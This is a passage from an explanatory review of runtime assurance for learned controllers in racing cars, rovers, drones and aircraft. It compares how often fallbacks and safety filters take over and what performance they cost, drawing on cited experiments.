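
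On a desktop computer, Maderbacher and colleagues needed about 10 milliseconds to check a command against the region they had already proved safe, but up to a second to extend that region. A car travelling at 10 metres per second could cover 10 metres in that time. The researchers therefore suggest that a machine with too little computing power to extend the region in time should let the fallback take over, save the unfamiliar state, and prove it safe afterwards. The fallback still intervenes the first time, but the learned controller can keep control when the machine next reaches that state.

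## How often do fallbacks take over in cars and ground robots, and what is lost?

The most detailed measurements on a ground vehicle come from an F1TENTH car, an open-source model racing car one-tenth of full size. In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues fitted the car with a runtime assurance system. A longer journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, added other moving cars and measured what happens when the decision module allows for larger errors in its model.

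The main learned controller is a neural network that converts camera images into steering angles. The researchers trained it to imitate a conventional program that follows a path along the middle of a simulated track. The track had no obstacles, so the network never learned to avoid them. It controls only the steering, while the throttle holds a constant speed of 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres per second.

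Every 50 milliseconds, the decision module computes the car's reachable set for the next second, assuming a constant steering angle. If the set touches a wall, a traffic cone or the reachable set of another car, the fallback takes over. It steers towards the widest gap ahead at no more than 0.3 metres per second and stops if anything comes within half a metre. The network gets control back only after its commands have passed the check for 30 cycles, or 1.5 seconds. In that time the fallback covers at most 0.45 metres, while a car travelling at 1.5 metres per second would cover 2.25 metres.

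### Why speed and narrow tracks cause takeovers

The decision module classified a smaller share of the network's commands as safe as the cars went faster. With two cars on the track and no obstacles, the share was 92% at 0.5 metres per second, 43% at 1 and 30% at 1.5. With three cars and obstacles, it was 93%, 34% and 19% at the same speeds.

Much of this follows from holding the steering fixed for a whole second in the calculation. Suppose a car 0.3 metres wide is in the middle of a track 0.9 metres wide, which leaves 0.3 metres of space on each side. Its wheels are straight, but the car is pointing 20 degrees towards one wall. At 0.5 metres per second it would drift 0.17 metres sideways in one second and pass the check, but at 1 metre per second it would drift 0.34 metres and fail. The network may be about to straighten the car, but the calculation does not account for that. On a track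 2 metres wide, the same car would have 0.85 metres of space on each side and would pass even at 1.5 metres per second.

Musau and colleagues measured utilisation for four learned controllers on a simulated track. Two were networks trained by imitation, one using a camera and the other a laser scanner. The other two were trained by reinforcement learning to make as much progress round the track as possible. The table gives the results without obstacles. Its average speeds are estimates that weight the speeds of the learned controller and the fallback by the share of time each was in control, assuming that the fallback always drives at 0.3 metres per second.

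| Learned controller | Utilisation at 0.5 m/s | At 1 m/s | At 1.5 m/s | Estimated average speed when set to 1 m/s | When set to 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, imitation | 94% | 79% | 53% | 0.85 m/s | 0.94 m/s |
| Laser network, imitation | 99% | 95% | 44% | 0.96 m/s | 0.82 m/s |
| Linear rule, reinforcement | 69% | 50% | 31% | 0.65 m/s | 0.67 m/s |
| Laser network, reinforcement | 50% | 11% | 9% | 0.38 m/s | 0.41 m/s |

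Raising the set speed by half, from 1 to 1.5 metres per second, would make the car with the camera network only about 10% faster over a lap. It would make the car with the imitation-trained laser network about 15% slower, because the extra time under the fallback outweighs the faster driving. These estimates leave out the time spent braking and accelerating. Including it would make the higher speed look even worse.

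At 1 metre per second, utilisation ranged from 11% to 95% across networks with the same safeguard on the same track. The network with the lowest utilisation had learned to take bends aggressively, which brought the vehicle close to the walls. Utilisation therefore depends on both the learned controller and the safeguard, and swapping the network can change it more than redesigning the safeguard would.

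The same controllers did far worse on the real car. It had no collisions in 80 runs without obstacles, but average utilisation was only 9% to 26%. The imitation-trained laser network, which had controlled the simulated car 95% of the time at 1 metre per second, controlled the real one only 14% to 18% of the time. The researchers attribute this mainly to the laboratory track, most of which was less than a metre wide, while the simulated track was at least 2 metres wide. The networks, trained in simulation, also coped badly with real sensor data. The researchers did not test the real car on a wide track, so the effects of the two causes can't be separated.

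More computing time helped only a little. When the researchers gave the decision module 25 milliseconds per check instead of 10, it could compute a tighter reachable set. Utilisation rose in six of eight comparisons, usually by only a few percentage points, and never exceeded 26%. The fixed steering angle was probably the larger problem, and computing the reachable set more precisely cannot correct it. The researchers would prefer to predict how the network will steer over the next second, but for a network that steers from camera images, they would have to generate the images it would receive during that time.

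### Collisions that the safeguard missed, and some it may have caused

The journal version tested three controllers with and without the safeguard, in 60 one-minute runs each way. It reports collisions as percentages for each setting, which convert to these totals:

| Controller | Runs with a collision, unprotected | Runs with a collision, protected |
|---|---|---|
| Path-tracking program | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
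| Camera network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Gap-following program | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The safeguard ended collisions for the path tracker but not for the network it had trained. All 12 of the network's remaining collisions happened with two cars on the track, most of them at the higher speeds. The design allows such failures because the decision module checks only whether the current command would hit something within a second, not whether the fallback could still recover. The researchers focused on the switching rule and assumed, without verifying it, that the fallback was safe. The fallback is a slower version of a program that won an F1TENTH race in 2019.

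Predicting much further ahead later eliminated the collisions, but the fallback then had control much more of the time. The utilisation figures in the tables come from the version that had the 12 collisions. A version that reliably prevented collisions would have had lower utilisation.

The gap-following program did worse with the safeguard in two settings, both with two cars travelling at 0.5 metres per second. It had no collisions without the safeguard but collided in all ten runs with it. The share of its commands judged safe also fell, from about 88% to 17%. The paper's text reports fewer collisions for this program, but its results show an increase from 6 to 10.

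The difference in speed is a plausible explanation. The other car was driving at 0.5 metres per second, so a car limited to 0.3 by its fallback could be hit from behind or stop in the other car's path. The decision module also assumes that other cars will hold their speed and direction. However, the fallback was also in use much of the time at the higher speed settings, without any collisions. The ten runs had nearly identical results, with the share of safe commands varying by a fraction of a percentage point, so they may be one accident repeated from similar starting positions rather than ten independent failures. Even one such accident shows that slowing down is not always the safe choice in traffic.

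In the unprotected runs, the share of safe commands was also a poor predictor of safety. At 0.5 metres per second, with obstacles and two cars, 97% of the path tracker's commands passed the check, yet it crashed in every run. A minute of driving contains 1,200 commands, and a few bad ones are enough to cause a crash. The gap follower tends to steer close to walls and other cars. At 1 metre per second with three cars, the decision module classified more than a third of its commands as unsafe, but the gap follower completed all ten unprotected runs without a collision. Most of the takeovers those commands would have triggered were unnecessary.

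### The cost of allowing for errors

In more than 6,000 one-minute simulations, the researchers varied how much error in its model of the car the decision module had to allow for, by widening the permitted range for constants such as those governing acceleration and the motor. The module had the car's exact position in half of the conditions and used a particle filter in the other half. A particle filter is a program that keeps many guesses about where the car is and refines them using sensor readings, and the module had to allow for every guess.

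| Assumed error in the model | Network's utilisation, exact position | Size of reachable set | Utilisation, particle filter | Size of reachable set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 2.9 | 77% | 10 |
| 10% | 80% | 7.5 | 73% | 16 |
| 20% | 63% | 15 | 58% | 24 |
| 30% | 45% | 24 | 42% | 34 |
| 40% | 37% | 39 | 18% | 592 |
| 45% | 38% | 48 | 1.6% | 2,443 |

The sizes are the sum of the areas of the boxes that make up the reachable set. Many boxes overlap, so only the growth is meaningful.

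When position was known exactly, raising the assumed error to 10% did not reduce utilisation, although the reachable set grew to two and a half times its original size. The fallback takes over only if the set touches a wall or obstacle, and the simulated track had enough free space for the larger set. Beyond 10%, the set began to reach walls and obstacles, and utilisation had halved by 35%. Utilisation was flat at first, then fell steeply, then levelled off, although the paper describes the decline as exponential.

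The two kinds of uncertainty reduced utilisation much more together than separately. Using the particle filter with a perfect model lowered it by 3 percentage points, and assuming a 45% error with exact position lowered it by 42. Combining them lowered it by 78, leaving the network in control for about one second in each minute. The wrapping effect is a likely cause, since the calculation starts from a larger set of positions and headings.

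An engineer who has measured a car carefully would not assume a 45% error, so the upper rows are more relevant to practice. On a wide track, the performance loss from modest error allowances seems acceptable. On the narrow laboratory track, where the reachable set already touched the walls, even a 10% allowance might have reduced performance substantially. Uncertainty about the other cars' positions and speeds mattered less because it had an effect only when those cars were close.

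A safeguard can assume one value for a condition and adjust it as the condition changes, instead of allowing for a range. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, built a safety filter that takes the road's grip as an input. They tested it in simulation with a controller that always left the track without the filter. When the filter had the correct grip, the car stayed on the track in every trial. Errors of about 0.1 in the friction coefficient were also harmless. But on a surface with a coefficient of 0.92, the car left the track in 43% of trials when the filter's value was 0.2 too high, and in 40% when it was 0.2 too low.

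Surprisingly, underestimating grip could also cause failures. The filter intervened more often when it assumed less grip, in up to 92% of control steps, but its corrections suited a slippery road and could steer the car off the track when the surface had more grip. Overestimating grip was still the worse error on slippery roads. With a true friction coefficient of 0.72, overestimating it by 0.2 led to failure in 73% of trials, compared with 17% for underestimating it by the same amount.

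Sahin and colleagues also tested a filter that allowed for grip 10% above or below the estimate. On tracks not used in its training, it averaged 12.66 metres per second, about 3% slower than the filter that assumed a single grip value, which averaged 13.07. Yet it intervened slightly less often, in 72.3% of steps compared with 74.2%.

### Lap times

Part of the loss on the F1TENTH car comes from switching completely to a controller that barely moves it. In 2019, *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* instead blended the steering of a camera-based network with that of a conventional lane-following program on a small indoor car. The network got about 95% of the weight on straights and 80% in bends. The car left the track 60% less often than under the network alone and drove faster, at 0.4 metres per second. But enough of a bad command can remain in the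 blend to cause an accident, so the paper recommends blending only where an occasional violation is tolerable.

Safety filters have since become the usual choice for racing. Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) used one on a 1:28-scale car in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*. The filter searches 80 times a second for a sequence of 60 future commands that starts as close as possible to the proposed command, keeps the car on the track and ends in a state known to be safe.

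The researchers trained a neural network on the real car, under this filter, to imitate an expert controller. In the first round of training, the network repeatedly steered to cut corners and the filter often corrected it. A few rounds later, it followed a line close to the expert's and needed almost no large corrections. The paper shows the corrections as colours along the car's path but gives no lap times, so it does not measure the effect on speed.

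*Neural Process-Based Reactive Controller for Autonomous Racing* (2026) compares lap times for a learned controller with and without a filter. Over five laps of an unfamiliar track, the network averaged 40.4 seconds without the filter and 40.6 with it, which is 0.5% slower. Average collisions per lap fell from 0.4 to 0.2, but that is a drop from two collisions to one, far too few to show that the filter made the car safer. The filter also more than doubled the average steering rate, which the lap times don't reflect. A different network was faster, at 39.5 seconds, but averaged 1.2 collisions per lap.

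Sahin and colleagues timed laps of a full-size electric car driven near the limit of its tyres' grip. They compared three versions of their filter: one trained on the test track's layout, one trained only on other tracks, and one adapted afterwards with data from the test track. Average lap times on an oval ranged from 17.85 to 18.43 seconds, a spread of 3.1%. The version trained only on other tracks averaged 18.08 seconds, between the other two.

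This 3.1% is the difference between filters, not the performance lost by using one. That loss could not be measured because the researchers had deliberately tuned the racing controller to drive too fast, and in simulation it left the track in every unprotected trial without completing a lap. The controller was also conventional. Only the filter was learned, and the researchers tested its safety but did not prove it. In separate runs, they told a professional driver to try to leave the course. The filter changed 84% of the driver's commands, and the car's centre of gravity stayed inside the boundaries in every session. The 84% reflects the driver's instructions and does not indicate how often the filter would intervene in normal driving.

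The losses are much larger when there are other cars to pass. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested three filters in 1,000 simulated F1TENTH races each. One filter was designed only to avoid danger. It kept 98.2% of races safe, but the car tended to get stuck behind a slower opponent, overtaking once per race on average and taking 111.4 seconds for two laps. Another filter was also designed to get the car ahead and keep it there. It was about as safe, at 98.0%, but the car averaged 9.6 overtakes and took 97.4 seconds, 13% less time.

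Most of that difference was avoidable conservatism, since the faster filter was almost as safe. But adding a goal can also make the results worse. The third filter's goal was for the car to get ahead, but not necessarily stay ahead, and only 57% of its races were safe. It was also the slowest, at 116.4 seconds, because the car could lose the lead after gaining it.

These results are consistent if the performance lost to a filter depends on how much of the task lies outside the filter's limits. On an empty track, a well-trained controller can follow nearly its preferred line, so the filter has little to correct. The limits may rule out overtaking altogether, as in the example of the car behind the lorry.

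### A slow rover in a corridor

Outside racing, a robot may be slow enough that its safeguard hardly ever acts. Nesti and colleagues sent a four-wheeled rover down a 20-metre corridor with two bends, steered by a neural network that reads distances from a laser scanner. The safeguard divides the space around the rover into three zones. It limits the rover to 1.5 metres per second when an obstacle enters the outer zone, and to 1 metre per second when one enters the middle zone. If an obstacle enters the inner zone, the rover stops, and a person must acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again.

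In a normal run, the rover reached the end of the corridor without any interventions. The network could not command more than 1 metre per second, so neither speed limit could affect it. The rover can reach about 3 metres per second, so the network's command range had already removed most of the potential speed before the safeguard could act.

The researchers then doubled the network's commands to imitate a cyber-attack. The safeguard now slowed the rover in both bends and also intervened on the straight, where the network had begun to weave at a speed it had not been trained at. The rover still finished without stopping. In another test, someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and it began an emergency stop within a tenth of a second.

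The safeguard interfered little, partly because its designers had made the zones at the rover's sides smaller than those in front. The corridor was only about two metres wide, and larger side zones would have caused many needless stops. The designers considered the smaller zones acceptable because the network was limited to 1 metre per second. In effect, they accepted a lower top speed to avoid needless stops, each of which would have left the rover waiting for a person.

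These demonstrations did not measure how often the safeguard acts, but they agree with the delivery robot's urban trial, in which takeovers were also rare. A slow machine with some room around it needs few takeovers. The F1TENTH car was no faster than many such robots, but it had less room, its safeguard projected its path a full second ahead at a fixed steering angle, and its networks drove close to the walls.

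### Safe driving and failed missions

A vehicle can avoid every collision and still fail at its task. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated motorway trips in which a car had to pass checkpoints, keep out of restricted areas and arrive before its fuel ran out. They inserted faults into the high-level commands, such as an instruction that would make the car miss a checkpoint.

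Without protection, the car completed 44% of 108 faulty missions. A Simplex system that considered only driving safety also completed 44%, although its fallback took over an average of 1.4 times per run. These takeovers may have saved some missions and lost others, but there was no sign in the experiment that ordinary safety takeovers were a major cause of failure. A collision-avoidance method that intervened about 50 times per run completed 40%, a difference within the margin of error.

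The researchers' own system also rejected commands that it predicted would make the mission impossible to complete. This raised the success rate to 73%, with 5.4 takeovers per run. In a smaller test of 36 runs, a neural network trained with reinforcement learning issued the commands and completed 28% of missions alone, 25% with the ordinary safeguard and 75% with the mission check. More interventions went with better performance because the faulty commands would have made the mission fail. The size of the gain depends on the faults, which the researchers placed at critical points such as just before a checkpoint.

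Looking further ahead reduced the number of takeovers here. With a horizon of one step, the fallback took over about 17 times per run and 52% of missions succeeded. With four steps, it took over about 5 times per run and 72% succeeded. On the F1TENTH car, a longer horizon increased takeovers. The results probably differ because an instruction to keep to a lane at a certain speed remains a realistic prediction for several steps, while a fixed steering angle soon does not. An early warning also leaves time to put the car back on course with a single correction.

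On trips without faults, the mission check rejected between 1% and 11% of workable commands, depending on the horizon. Success rates on those trips ranged from 67% to 100%, but they are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests very few runs, and there is no unprotected result to compare them with.

The fallback took over in all 30 of the faulty missions that the new system failed. It could only follow its lane and slow down, so it was little help when the car needed to change lanes in dense traffic to reach a checkpoint. In 24 of the 30, the car also broke a driving-safety rule. The car needed a fallback that could change lanes safely or plan a new route. Detecting bad commands sooner would not have prevented most of these failures.

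## How often do fallbacks take over in drones and aircraft models, and what is lost?

In tests with drones and simulated aircraft, the main controller has kept control from about half to more than 96% of the time. These figures are weaker evidence about learned controllers than the ones for cars, because most of the tests protected a hand-written program, a standard autopilot or a human pilot. Neural networks have also flown real drones, and *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes one that did so without changes after training. But in the experiments that measured most closely how much protection reduced performance, any neural network was usually the decision module or the fallback rather than the main controller.

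### A safe rule that never uses the main controller

Miller and colleagues studied the switching rule and argued against the standard one using the example of a machine with two safe positions, A and B. The untrusted controller can move it between them forever, but the fallback can keep it safe only at A, so the standard rule never allows the move to B.

To measure the loss, the researchers award one point for each step under the untrusted controller and discount each later point by a further factor of γ, which is slightly less than 1. The standard rule scores 0. Leaving the untrusted controller in charge forever is just as safe and scores 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 200 points when γ is 0.995.

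In a companion example, the untrusted controller also crashes the machine from B, so a rule that checks only whether the next state is safe would let the machine move to B and crash. Checking a few more steps ahead does not fix this, because a crash can become unavoidable more steps in advance than the rule checks.

The two machines are indistinguishable at A. They differ only in what the untrusted controller does at B, so a switching rule can earn the 200 points only by relying on that controller's behaviour. A rule fitted to one network may be unsafe after retraining, so engineers would have to repeat the safety work.

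### A penalty that makes the best rule safe

Reinforcement learning normally trades safety against reward. If a crash costs 50 points and a dangerous shortcut earns 60, the highest-scoring rule takes the shortcut. To rule this out, Miller and colleagues calculate the penalty for an unsafe state from r_max, the most a rule can earn in one step, and n, the number of states:

p = −r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

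A run can earn at most r_max/(1 − γ) in total, even if it never ends. Suppose the machine behaves predictably and the rule's choice depends only on the current state. Then any unsafe run becomes unsafe in fewer than n steps, because a run that stayed safe for longer would have returned to an earlier state and would repeat the same safe loop forever. Even after fewer than n steps of discounting, the penalty is larger than the total reward, so every unsafe run has a negative score. A safe run scores at least zero because ordinary rewards are never negative. The best rule is therefore safe whenever a safe rule exists.

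The formula is hard to use as it stands because, with γ at 0.995, a machine with 100,000 states would need a penalty more than 200 digits long. The researchers instead set n to the length of a training run, which was 400 steps in most scenarios. For a reward of one point per step, this gives a penalty of about 1,500. The argument then covers only violations within those 400 steps. Because training may not find the best rule, they tested the rule after each of 20 rounds and kept the best performer among those that had caused no violations.

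### Five simulated formations

In each of the five test scenarios, a follower has to stay close behind a leader without hitting it. The simplest has a car on a straight road. The others have a vehicle steering in two dimensions, the same vehicle with an obstacle in its way, an aircraft flying in three dimensions among buildings and other obstacles, and a group of four followers. The researchers wrote all the controllers by hand, and only the switching rule was a neural network. The tests therefore compare switching rules, and their utilisation figures cannot be carried over to learned controllers.

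The researchers compared their rule with a reachability rule, which computes where the untrusted controller could take the follower within a set time and switches to the fallback if any of those states is unsafe. They also trained a second version of their own rule, rewarding it for keeping the follower in a zone behind the leader instead of for using the untrusted controller. The table shows average utilisation over 100 randomised trials, with the follower's mean distance from the leader in brackets. For the group of four, the distance is to the nearest aircraft.

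| Scenario | Learned rule, rewarded for utilisation | Learned rule, rewarded for position | Reachability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a straight road | 65% (12.3) | 6% (11.6) | 20% (19.5) |
| Vehicle in a plane | 57% (177) | 13% (223) | 7% (99) |
| Vehicle in a plane, with obstacle | 53% (377) | 48% (373) | 78% (339) |
| Aircraft in three dimensions | 89% (391) | 60% (388) | 48% (651) |
| Four followers | 47% (276) | 47% (276) | 54% (404) |

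For the single aircraft, the learned rule raised utilisation from 48% to 89%. With an obstacle in the plane, reachability had the higher utilisation, at 78% to 53%. No rule caused a violation in these trials, but a rule that failed 3% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 100 trials without a failure.

Miller and colleagues suggest that their rule had little to optimise because, with the obstacle present, safety determined almost every choice. But the reachability rule used the untrusted controller 50% more than theirs did without a violation, so there seems to have been room for improvement. Their other explanation, that training had produced a safe rule but not the best one, fits this result better.

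The reachability rule also came closer to collision in that scenario. In three runs with different starting conditions, the follower's minimum time to collision was between 32 and 76 milliseconds under reachability and between 179 and 208 under the learned rule. In a run with four followers, it was about 1 millisecond under reachability and 212 under the learned rule. Some of reachability's extra utilisation may therefore have come from accepting smaller margins. With the single aircraft, the learned rule had both higher utilisation and larger margins, at least 639 milliseconds compared with at most 530 under reachability.

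The aircraft's 48% comes from a reachability rule that checked only whether states were safe, so it does not measure what is lost by switching at the edge of the recoverable set. The researchers checked recoverability only on the straight road, where they could calculate the recoverable set exactly. For the aircraft, a rule based on recoverability might have scored higher, because it would need to trust the untrusted controller for only one step at a time, or lower, because it would also reject safe states from which the fallback could not recover. In one of the three separate runs on the straight road, the reachability rule recorded a violation that a correctly computed recoverable set should have prevented.

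The learned rule was faster to compute in every case. For the single aircraft, it took 3 to 4 milliseconds per decision, while reachability took 178 to 193. With four followers, the learned rule took about 6 milliseconds and reachability took 876, which is too slow for most control loops.

### When utilisation hardly matters

Changing the reward cut utilisation from 89% to 60% but barely changed the mean distance to the leader, which went from 391 to 388. The learned controller and the fallback were nearly interchangeable. Both tracked a point behind the leader, but the fallback aimed for the leader's altitude instead of slightly below it and did not speed up to catch up. Because the performance gap between them was small, the large change in f made little difference to the estimated performance loss, f·(J_L − J_F).

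On the straight road, the fallback may have been the better controller. The untrusted controller applied full acceleration whenever the car was behind its target point and full braking otherwise, while the fallback adjusted acceleration in proportion to the error, which gives a much smoother approach. When the researchers rewarded position alone, the switching rule could use whichever controller worked better, and it selected the fallback 94% of the time. Utilisation of the untrusted controller fell from 65% to 6%, but performance did not suffer, as the car stayed slightly closer to the leader.

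Low utilisation was sometimes harmful. Under the reachability rule, the aircraft trailed the leader by an average of 651, two-thirds further than under either learned rule. This comparison is rough because the follower is supposed to stay some way behind, so a shorter distance is not always better. In the plane without an obstacle, the rule trained to hold position kept the vehicle further from the leader than the rule trained for utilisation. The share of time spent in the target zone would have been a better measure of the task.

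### A fallback that ends the flight

The followers in these tests could switch back and forth, so a needless intervention delayed them by a few seconds. On the simulated drone of Lazarus and colleagues, it ends the mission because the fallback is a parachute. They too trained the switching rule with reinforcement learning, but they avoided a neural network because engineers must be able to verify the decision module. The rule calculates two weighted sums, one for continuing and one for opening the parachute, and picks the action with the higher value. The full simulation has more than 250 variables, but the rule uses only the drone's distance from the edges of its permitted airspace, its velocity, the wind and whether the parachute is already open.

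Training penalizes the rule by one point if the drone leaves its airspace and by a smaller amount, α, if the parachute opens. Opening the parachute lowers the expected penalty roughly when the chance of leaving exceeds α. If α is 0.2, four out of five openings at exactly that threshold would be unnecessary. Raising α saves more missions but lets more drones leave their airspace.

Such a rule is hard to train because reinforcement learning has to try actions at random to discover their effects, and opening the parachute once ends the flight. If the program has a one in 200 chance of opening the parachute at each step, a flight of 1,000 steps has a 99% chance of ending early. In the researchers' first attempts, the parachute opened on every flight, so the program never received the larger reward for completing a mission. The researchers solved this by starting the training with recorded flights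 in which a simple rule opened the parachute whenever the drone came within a fixed distance of the edge.

The simple rule also served as the baseline. It treats a drone flying parallel to the edge of its airspace, which is in little danger, the same as one flying straight at the edge with a tailwind. A trigger distance large enough to save the second drone will end many flights like the first. The learned rule accounts for direction and wind, and it consistently kept more drones inside their airspace for the same share of flights ended by parachute.

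Lazarus and colleagues show these results as curves and do not list the intervention rates, but the test conditions set a minimum. About a quarter of unprotected flights left the airspace, so a perfect decision module would have opened the parachute on about that share of flights, and only openings beyond that would have been needless. That share depends on the wind and the conventional path-following autopilot used in the tests, so a learned controller could have needed the parachute more or less often.

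### Neural networks as the fallback

A fallback normally has to be simple enough to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed that requirement, so that a neural network could serve as the fallback. At each step, the main controller proposes a command and the fallback adds the commands it would send afterwards. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If the machine stays safe throughout and ends in a condition that will remain safe, such as aircraft flying steadily apart, the module stores the sequence and sends its first command. Otherwise, the machine continues with the last sequence that passed.

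The system always keeps a checked command sequence in reserve, so a bad proposal from either controller cannot cause a collision if the model used for checking is accurate. A poor fallback reduces performance because it sometimes fails to find a safe continuation that exists, and the main controller is then overridden unnecessarily. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the main controller always stays in control if it proposes only recoverable commands, the fallback finds a safe continuation whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe sequence. Real systems will not fully meet the last two conditions, which makes them conservative.

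The researchers tested Black-Box Simplex on groups of simulated F-16s that start evenly spaced around a circle and fly towards the opposite side, so their courses meet in the middle. Black-Box Simplex had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart. A conventional autopilot follows the courses, and the fallback is a set of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks handle one other aircraft at a time, and each aircraft followed the warning about the closest one. For comparison, the researchers also let the networks override the autopilot directly, with no decision module to check the result.

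| Number of aircraft | Closest approach, networks unchecked | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 7 | 277 feet | at least 1,500 feet |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the unchecked networks kept the aircraft more than three times as far apart as necessary and pushed them much further off their direct courses. With three aircraft, the same networks let two aircraft pass within 175 feet of each other. Simulating the outcome of each command corrected both errors. No single adjustment to the networks' caution would have done so, because the first error required less caution and the second required more.

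The F-16 results include separation distances but not how often the fallback acted or how much longer the flights became. Mehmood and colleagues counted interventions in a simulation of 12 robots crossing a circle. The decision module rejected 10 proposals, and every robot still reached its target. The closest pass was 1.724 units, just above the permitted minimum of 1.7.

Margins as thin as half a foot were possible only because the decision module and the simulated aircraft used the same equations. With real sensors and weather, the module would have to check a range of possible positions for each aircraft and would reject more sequences. Computing time could also lower utilisation. On the researchers' laptop, the model simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. At that speed, simulating one minute of flight for 15 aircraft, one after another, would take about 16 seconds,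 but the system chooses new commands every 2 seconds. If a check runs out of time, the aircraft follow the stored sequence, so a slow computer would make the system more conservative but not less safe.

### Mission times for a patrol drone

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) measured how much longer a drone takes to complete a task when protected by *SOTER*, their programming framework for building runtime assurance systems. In the test, the drone patrolled a small city with fixed, known obstacles. Its main controller came from PX4, an open-source autopilot, and sometimes overshot into obstacles during fast manoeuvres. The fallback was a slower controller built with a safety guarantee. The decision module switched to the fallback if any possible command could bring the drone into an obstacle within the next two checking periods, and returned control to the main controller once the drone was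 well clear.

On a course of four waypoints, the drone averaged 10 seconds with PX4 alone, at the risk of collision. It averaged 14 seconds (40% longer) with the complete runtime assurance system and 24 seconds (140% longer) with the fallback alone.

These times give a rough estimate of utilisation. PX4 covers a tenth of the course each second and the fallback covers a twenty-fourth, so finishing in 14 seconds requires about 7 seconds under each, or around 50% utilisation. The fallback's true share may have been smaller, because braking and turning back also take time.

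The figure was very different in a longer trial, in which the drone flew about 1,500 kilometres between randomly chosen points over 104 hours of simulation. The main controllers were in charge for more than 96% of the time. Fallbacks took over to prevent a failure 109 times, or about once an hour. With the same two speeds, 96% utilisation would lower average speed by about 2%. The short course probably had a higher share of sharp turns close to obstacles, while flights between random points included more open space. A utilisation figure for this drone is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the route.

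The drone also crashed 34 times during the 104 hours, each time because the computer did not run the fallback program soon enough after the decision module commanded the switch. The 109 takeovers include only the switches that worked, so about a quarter of all emergency switches came too late. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program will run, would prevent these crashes. Without one, engineers would have to make the drone switch earlier to allow for the delay, which would lower utilisation. As with the small racing car, the high utilisation figure comes from a version that still had collisions.

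Some of the conservatism came from a separate safeguard, unrelated to obstacles, that lands the drone when its battery may not last. It assumes the fastest possible discharge over the next two checking periods and reserves enough charge to land from the greatest height the drone can reach, whatever its actual height. A drone flying low will land with charge to spare. The mission can resume only when the battery is above 85%. Such landings may explain why the fallbacks' time in control could have averaged as much as two minutes for each of the 109 takeovers in the 104 hours.

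Desai and colleagues also flew a figure-of-eight with a controller built from data. It followed the loop closely on some flights and strayed dangerously on others. They give no mission times for this controller, so the 40% delay applies only to PX4.

### A small drone that bounces off its limits

A drone can also lose performance by flying jerkily, as in an experiment by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues that compared safety filters that minimised corrections over one step and over ten. The drone, a palm-sized Crazyflie, had to swing 1.5 metres to either side of a central point, but the filters allowed only 0.75 metres. The target was out of bounds two-thirds of the time, and at its fastest it moved at nearly twice the drone's speed limit of half a metre per second. The filters had to intervene constantly, so the correction counts do not indicate how often the filters would act on a sensible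 flight path.

Near the limit, the one-step filter repeatedly pushed the drone back and then let it approach again. This behaviour, called chattering, made the drone bounce by an average of 16.3 centimetres. The ten-step filter began correcting earlier and reduced the bounce to 3.6 centimetres. Compared with unprotected flight, commands changed nearly 12 times as abruptly with the one-step filter and more than twice as abruptly with the ten-step filter. In simulation, the ten-step filter took about 60% more computing time than the one-step filter.

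A filter that penalises every abrupt change of command can also smooth the flight, but it made corrections at 299 of the 497 steps, compared with 194 for the ten-step filter. In simulation, it altered rapid movements that were safe, which the other filters did not. That would be a serious loss for a learned controller whose advantage is quick reactions.

None of this shows up in the distance the drone lost at each end of its swing. The filters kept the drone well inside the 0.75-metre limit, which the researchers attribute to the strict speed limit and to large errors in their model of the drone. They measured those errors in test flights and set the filter to allow for the largest one. A more accurate model would have let the drone use more of its permitted space, whichever filter it flew with.

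The Crazyflie's controller was conventional, but the researchers also tested the filters on two neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The networks moved a simulated cart back and forth with a pole balanced on top. Filters that considered more steps made the commands up to 73% less abrupt across these networks and a conventional controller. Chattering does not seem to depend on whether the controller is learned. Any controller that keeps heading for a forbidden region can cause it.

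### An F-16 pushed against its limits

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a blending filter on the X-62 VISTA, a full-size F-16 jet modified to fly under experimental software. The tests covered 14 test points over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California in September 2024. Because a human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits, the results are evidence of how close to a limit a filter can let an aircraft fly, but not of how often a learned controller would trigger it.

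The filter, called Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = exp(−β·max(0, h))

The software simulates the backup turn as if it began immediately, and h is the smallest safety margin along the way. When h is zero, the turn only just keeps the aircraft within its limits, so λ is 1 and the backup has full control. As h grows, λ falls towards zero and the pilot's command passes through almost unchanged. The constant β determines how quickly λ falls.

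As an invented example, suppose h is measured in feet above a minimum altitude and β is 0.005 per foot. The backup's share of the command would be under 1% at 1,000 feet, 22% at 300 feet and 61% at 100 feet. Doubling β would reduce the share at 300 feet to 5%, but control would pass to the backup more suddenly. Because λ never reaches zero, the filter technically changes every command on which the pilot and the backup disagree. The average value of λ would therefore be more informative than utilisation.

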